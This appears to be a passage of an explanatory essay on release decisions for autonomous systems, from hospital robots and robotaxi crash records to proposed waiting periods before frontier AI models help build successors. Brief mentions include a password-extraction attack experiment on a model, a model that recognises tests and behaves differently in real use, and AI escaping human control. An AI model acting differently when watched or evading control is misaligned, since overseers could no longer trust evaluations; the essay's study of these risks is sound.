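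Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A car may never have encountered one, but it doesn't need to identify the disco ball to avoid the person carrying it. In the hospital, a robot that stops for any solid object in its path could avoid hitting a fallen patient, a dropped tray or a toy without training on each.

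People seem able to handle rare events on the road without having met each one before. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, and suggest that models with better general reasoning might also need less experience of each rare event. Koopman recalls seeing a dog in the road and a person at the roadside. He had not needed training for that situation to slow down when something looked odd. He then realised that the dog was on its hind legs, pulling against a leash he couldn't see. He accepts that people can often extrapolate like this, but thinks that machine learning lacks the common sense to do it reliably. Even in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he granted that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations would help.

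The recent evidence is mixed. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, training on 33 passwords greatly reduced the risk of leaking seven others. In a harder version, one model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before training and in none afterwards. The skill carried over to new passwords, but these came with the same kinds of attack as the old ones, so the experiment did not test whether it would carry over to a new kind of attack.

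The rewording effect that Angell and colleagues measured is evidence against the reply, because a model that had fully learned to refuse a harmful request would also refuse it when it was reworded. Waymo's school-bus update is another counterexample, because the fix did not fully carry over even to other cases of the same problem.

A developer can test how well a system's skill carries over to new situations by leaving whole kinds of situation out of training. The hospital robot's maker could train it on trolleys, mops and balloons, then test it on dropped trays and trailing drip lines. If the robot handled these about as well as the familiar objects, the maker would have some reason to expect it to handle other unfamiliar objects too. But the robot that drives over fallen patients could also pass this test, unless someone had thought to include a person lying on the floor.

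## Whether to wait for proof or learn from release

The hospital can reduce, but not remove, its doubt about how the robot treats fallen patients. It could supervise the robot until very little doubt remains, or release it and watch for injuries. Under either plan, the hospital can estimate its doubt statistically, but someone has to decide how much is acceptable and who should bear the risk. Specialists have argued about this most over driverless cars, where delay may also lead to deaths.

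### The case for early release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared policies that would allow sales of self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the comparison covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve.

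Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting never reduced deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, according to a speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*. The calculation assumes that 35,000 people would die each year if humans did all the driving, and that self-driving cars take over another 2% of all miles each year after release. If the country waits until year 16 to release cars that are 90% safer than human drivers, they save about 76,000 lives by year 30. The table shows what happens if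 it releases cars in year 1 instead.

| Cars released in year 1 | Lives saved over 30 years | Difference from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% safer at first, improving steadily to 90% safer in year 15 | 271,000 | 195,000 more |
| 50% more dangerous at first, improving steadily to 90% safer in year 15 | 254,000 | 178,000 more |
| 10% safer throughout | 33,000 | 43,000 fewer |

In the first row, nearly three quarters of the advantage comes after year 15, when both policies have equally safe cars but early release has put more of them on the road. The advantage therefore depends little on how safe the cars are at release, and almost entirely on whether they improve afterwards and whether waiting delays their adoption. RAND argues that cars improve faster once they are in use, but nobody can verify that on the day of release.

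### Objections to early release

Koopman and other critics object that the policy treats the company's predicted safety gain as known. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to confirm that a car's death rate is 10% lower than that of human drivers. That is almost 190 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A much larger improvement can be confirmed in far fewer miles, especially for injuries. But a policy with a 10% threshold allows cars whose makers cannot tell whether they have met it.

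Another objection concerns consent. In the second row of the table, the cars kill about 2,450 more people in the first five years than human drivers would have. Many of those killed would be pedestrians or drivers of other cars, who never agreed to take part, and the people saved later are mostly different people. Defenders of early release can reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. This is a good answer when the new cars reduce the risk to everyone, but it doesn't justify raising the risk to one group for the benefit of another.

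An average can hide such a shift. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 30 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Similarly, a hospital robot might spare porters 20 back injuries a year and knock over five patients. Injuries would fall overall, but patients would be worse off. This is why Koopman and Widen want a separate check on the risk to vulnerable people.

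### Which standard to meet

The standard "better than a human driver" varies by city. In the benchmarks that Waymo uses, human drivers are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A self-driving car involved in 3 per million miles would be better than a human driver in San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta, but worse in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The choice of human benchmark also matters, because the average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its cars with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It can't calculate a real-world crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles tried a different strict benchmark, drivers of recent car models, and found that it made little difference.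 Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

The other common standard is *absence of unreasonable risk*. Waymo applies it before a release, and it resembles the test in California's permit rules. A car can crash less often than human drivers and still fail this standard, for example if its maker knows about a serious hazard it could easily fix. Waymo's injury rate was far below the human rate during the months when its cars were illegally passing school buses.

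A company that profits from a release has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as "unreasonable", because the word has no agreed meaning. A comparison with human drivers leaves less room for interpretation, but a company can only make it after releasing the car. The first standard therefore works best before release and the second afterwards. Waymo states that its crash comparisons do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before release, then uses the crash data to check it.

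### What the crash records show

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver to human benchmarks in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They built the benchmarks from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

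Waymo has since updated the comparison to cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The intervals below come from applying the standard formula for rare events to Waymo's crash counts, with the human benchmark taken as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
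| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 94 | 93% (85–97%) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, but a bad benchmark could exaggerate them. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't yet adjust for time of day.

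The data cover everyone hurt in a crash, including people outside the car, which partly addresses the worry about shifting risk. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The improvement was smaller in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as one between two drivers swerving around it, and it doesn't count delays to fire engines. It also excludes motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Another limit, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped.

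This record is still too short to settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than the record covers, and a test that allowed one death would require about 435 million. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. The low number of serious crashes is good evidence that deaths will also be rare, if Waymo's serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers.

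Tesla's unsupervised record is much shorter. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin would average about 1.2 injury crashes over the 380,000 miles that Compton reported in July, so a car no safer than a human would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without one. By October, Tesla had reached nearly 2 million unsupervised miles. Human drivers would average about 6.5 injury crashes over that distance, so a full count of Tesla's would be informative.

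Tesla's reports to NHTSA give some reason for caution. In July, Tesla filed four more crash reports for its automated driving system, including one that involved a remote operator (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). The agency is also reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and it estimates the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

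*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have recently increased faster than miles driven, both for the robotaxis and for customers' supervised cars. Among the supervised cars, city crashes in which an airbag deployed rose 186% in a year, to 414 between January and September. But the share of miles driven off motorways also rose, from 36% to 42%. City driving is harder, so this shift could have raised the overall crash rate even if the software had not become worse.

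### Good results from a poor decision

Waymo's results don't prove that the company had enough evidence when it first removed its drivers. Suppose ten hospitals each release a different robot after 3,000 clean trips, and five of the robots are ten times worse than the target. The other five will do well, and their managers may cite the results as proof of good judgement, although they had the same evidence as the managers whose robots hurt people. Judging a release criterion requires looking at every system that passed it, including those that companies later withdrew, such as Cruise's cars in San Francisco.

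A company can also accumulate millions of miles from only a few release decisions. If all 20 of a company's releases had been safe, the zero-failure formula would still allow a chance as high as 14% that the next one was unsafe. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so an unusually bad version that drove only a small share of the miles could be hard to detect.

A company can make its record more informative by writing down a predicted crash rate before each release, because a low crash rate that nobody predicted might be luck. If the results repeatedly match the predictions, outsiders have a reason to trust the company's prediction method as well as the car.

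### When learning from release is defensible

The risk of learning from release depends on how much harm the system can do before someone stops it:

harm before withdrawal = trips per day × days until withdrawal × average harm per trip.

A small fleet makes fewer trips and a low speed limit reduces the harm per trip, but the total harm also depends on how long the harm takes to become visible. Suppose the hospital robots deliver the wrong medicine on one trip in 10,000, and the harm takes 30 days to appear. By then, the full fleet would have made 3 million trips and harmed about 300 patients, while ten robots would have harmed about three.

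The harm also has to be reversible. A hospital can improve its next linen delivery after a late one, but what it learns from a patient's death does not help that patient. The RAND argument works because people can still improve the cars after a bad year on the roads. It would not work for a system whose first serious failure could prevent people from correcting it.

Finally, the hospital must be able to withdraw the robots. If it has dismissed its porters and sold its trolleys, stopping the fleet would leave wards without supplies, so managers might keep a dangerous robot running. Keeping a few porters costs money, but it makes the promise to withdraw the robots credible.

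Even when all these conditions hold, the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. The hospital could reduce this unfairness by keeping the first robots away from frail patients and by agreeing beforehand to compensate anyone the robots injure.

### A waiting period for AI models

AI companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones, often before releasing them to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a law requiring a company that has trained a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each AI builds a more powerful successor without human understanding. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able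 to soon.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which allowed it to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This suggests a delay can be useful if staff spend it on safety, although the number of fixes doesn't show how many serious problems remain.

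Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because people may die while a useful technology is delayed, which is also why Kalra and Groves oppose waiting for nearly perfect cars. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the comparison with cars is limited, because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successor through the code and data it produces. If nobody noticed, withdrawing the first model would not remove the problem. Harm from an AI that had escaped human control might also be irreversible.

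A waiting period provides evidence of safety only if evaluators use it to look for flaws. Suppose they run 10,000 realistic tasks a day and see no harmful actions. After 14 days they could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 47,000 tasks, and after 60 days, below one in 200,000. If the model recognises the tests, those limits may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Some failures also take time to develop. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents are harder to find in a short test, and suggests that the minimum wait may need to grow as models improve. Under that proposal, the company would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor before the wait began, so that it could not test one version and use another.

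Several critics think the proposed wait is much too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay AI that far surpasses humans by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by about 37 days, because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two.

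Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates more simply that if only six generations of models remain before people lose control, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course for such an outcome should stop, whatever its competitors do.

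Other critics think Amodei's plan asks too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls it "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. He had earlier warned that mandatory testing would create queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China (Fortune, 2026). The small-business objection is weaker against the waiting period itself, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. The China objection is harder to answer, because a long wait in one country gives developers elsewhere time to catch up. Lifland accepts this and concludes that a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

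A waiting period would be more useful as a minimum than as a release criterion. If the end of the wait were enough to permit release, a company could find serious problems during a 60-day wait and still use the model on day 61. Amodei's wider plan addresses this by requiring risk assessments and outside tests, and by letting the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Officials would then have to decide which risks are unacceptable, and Lifland doubts they can do so without contested judgements, given the current state of risk assessment.

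The plan also affects who pays if the judgement is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Under a fault-based rule, victims may have no claim if the company took reasonable care, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than everything it owned.
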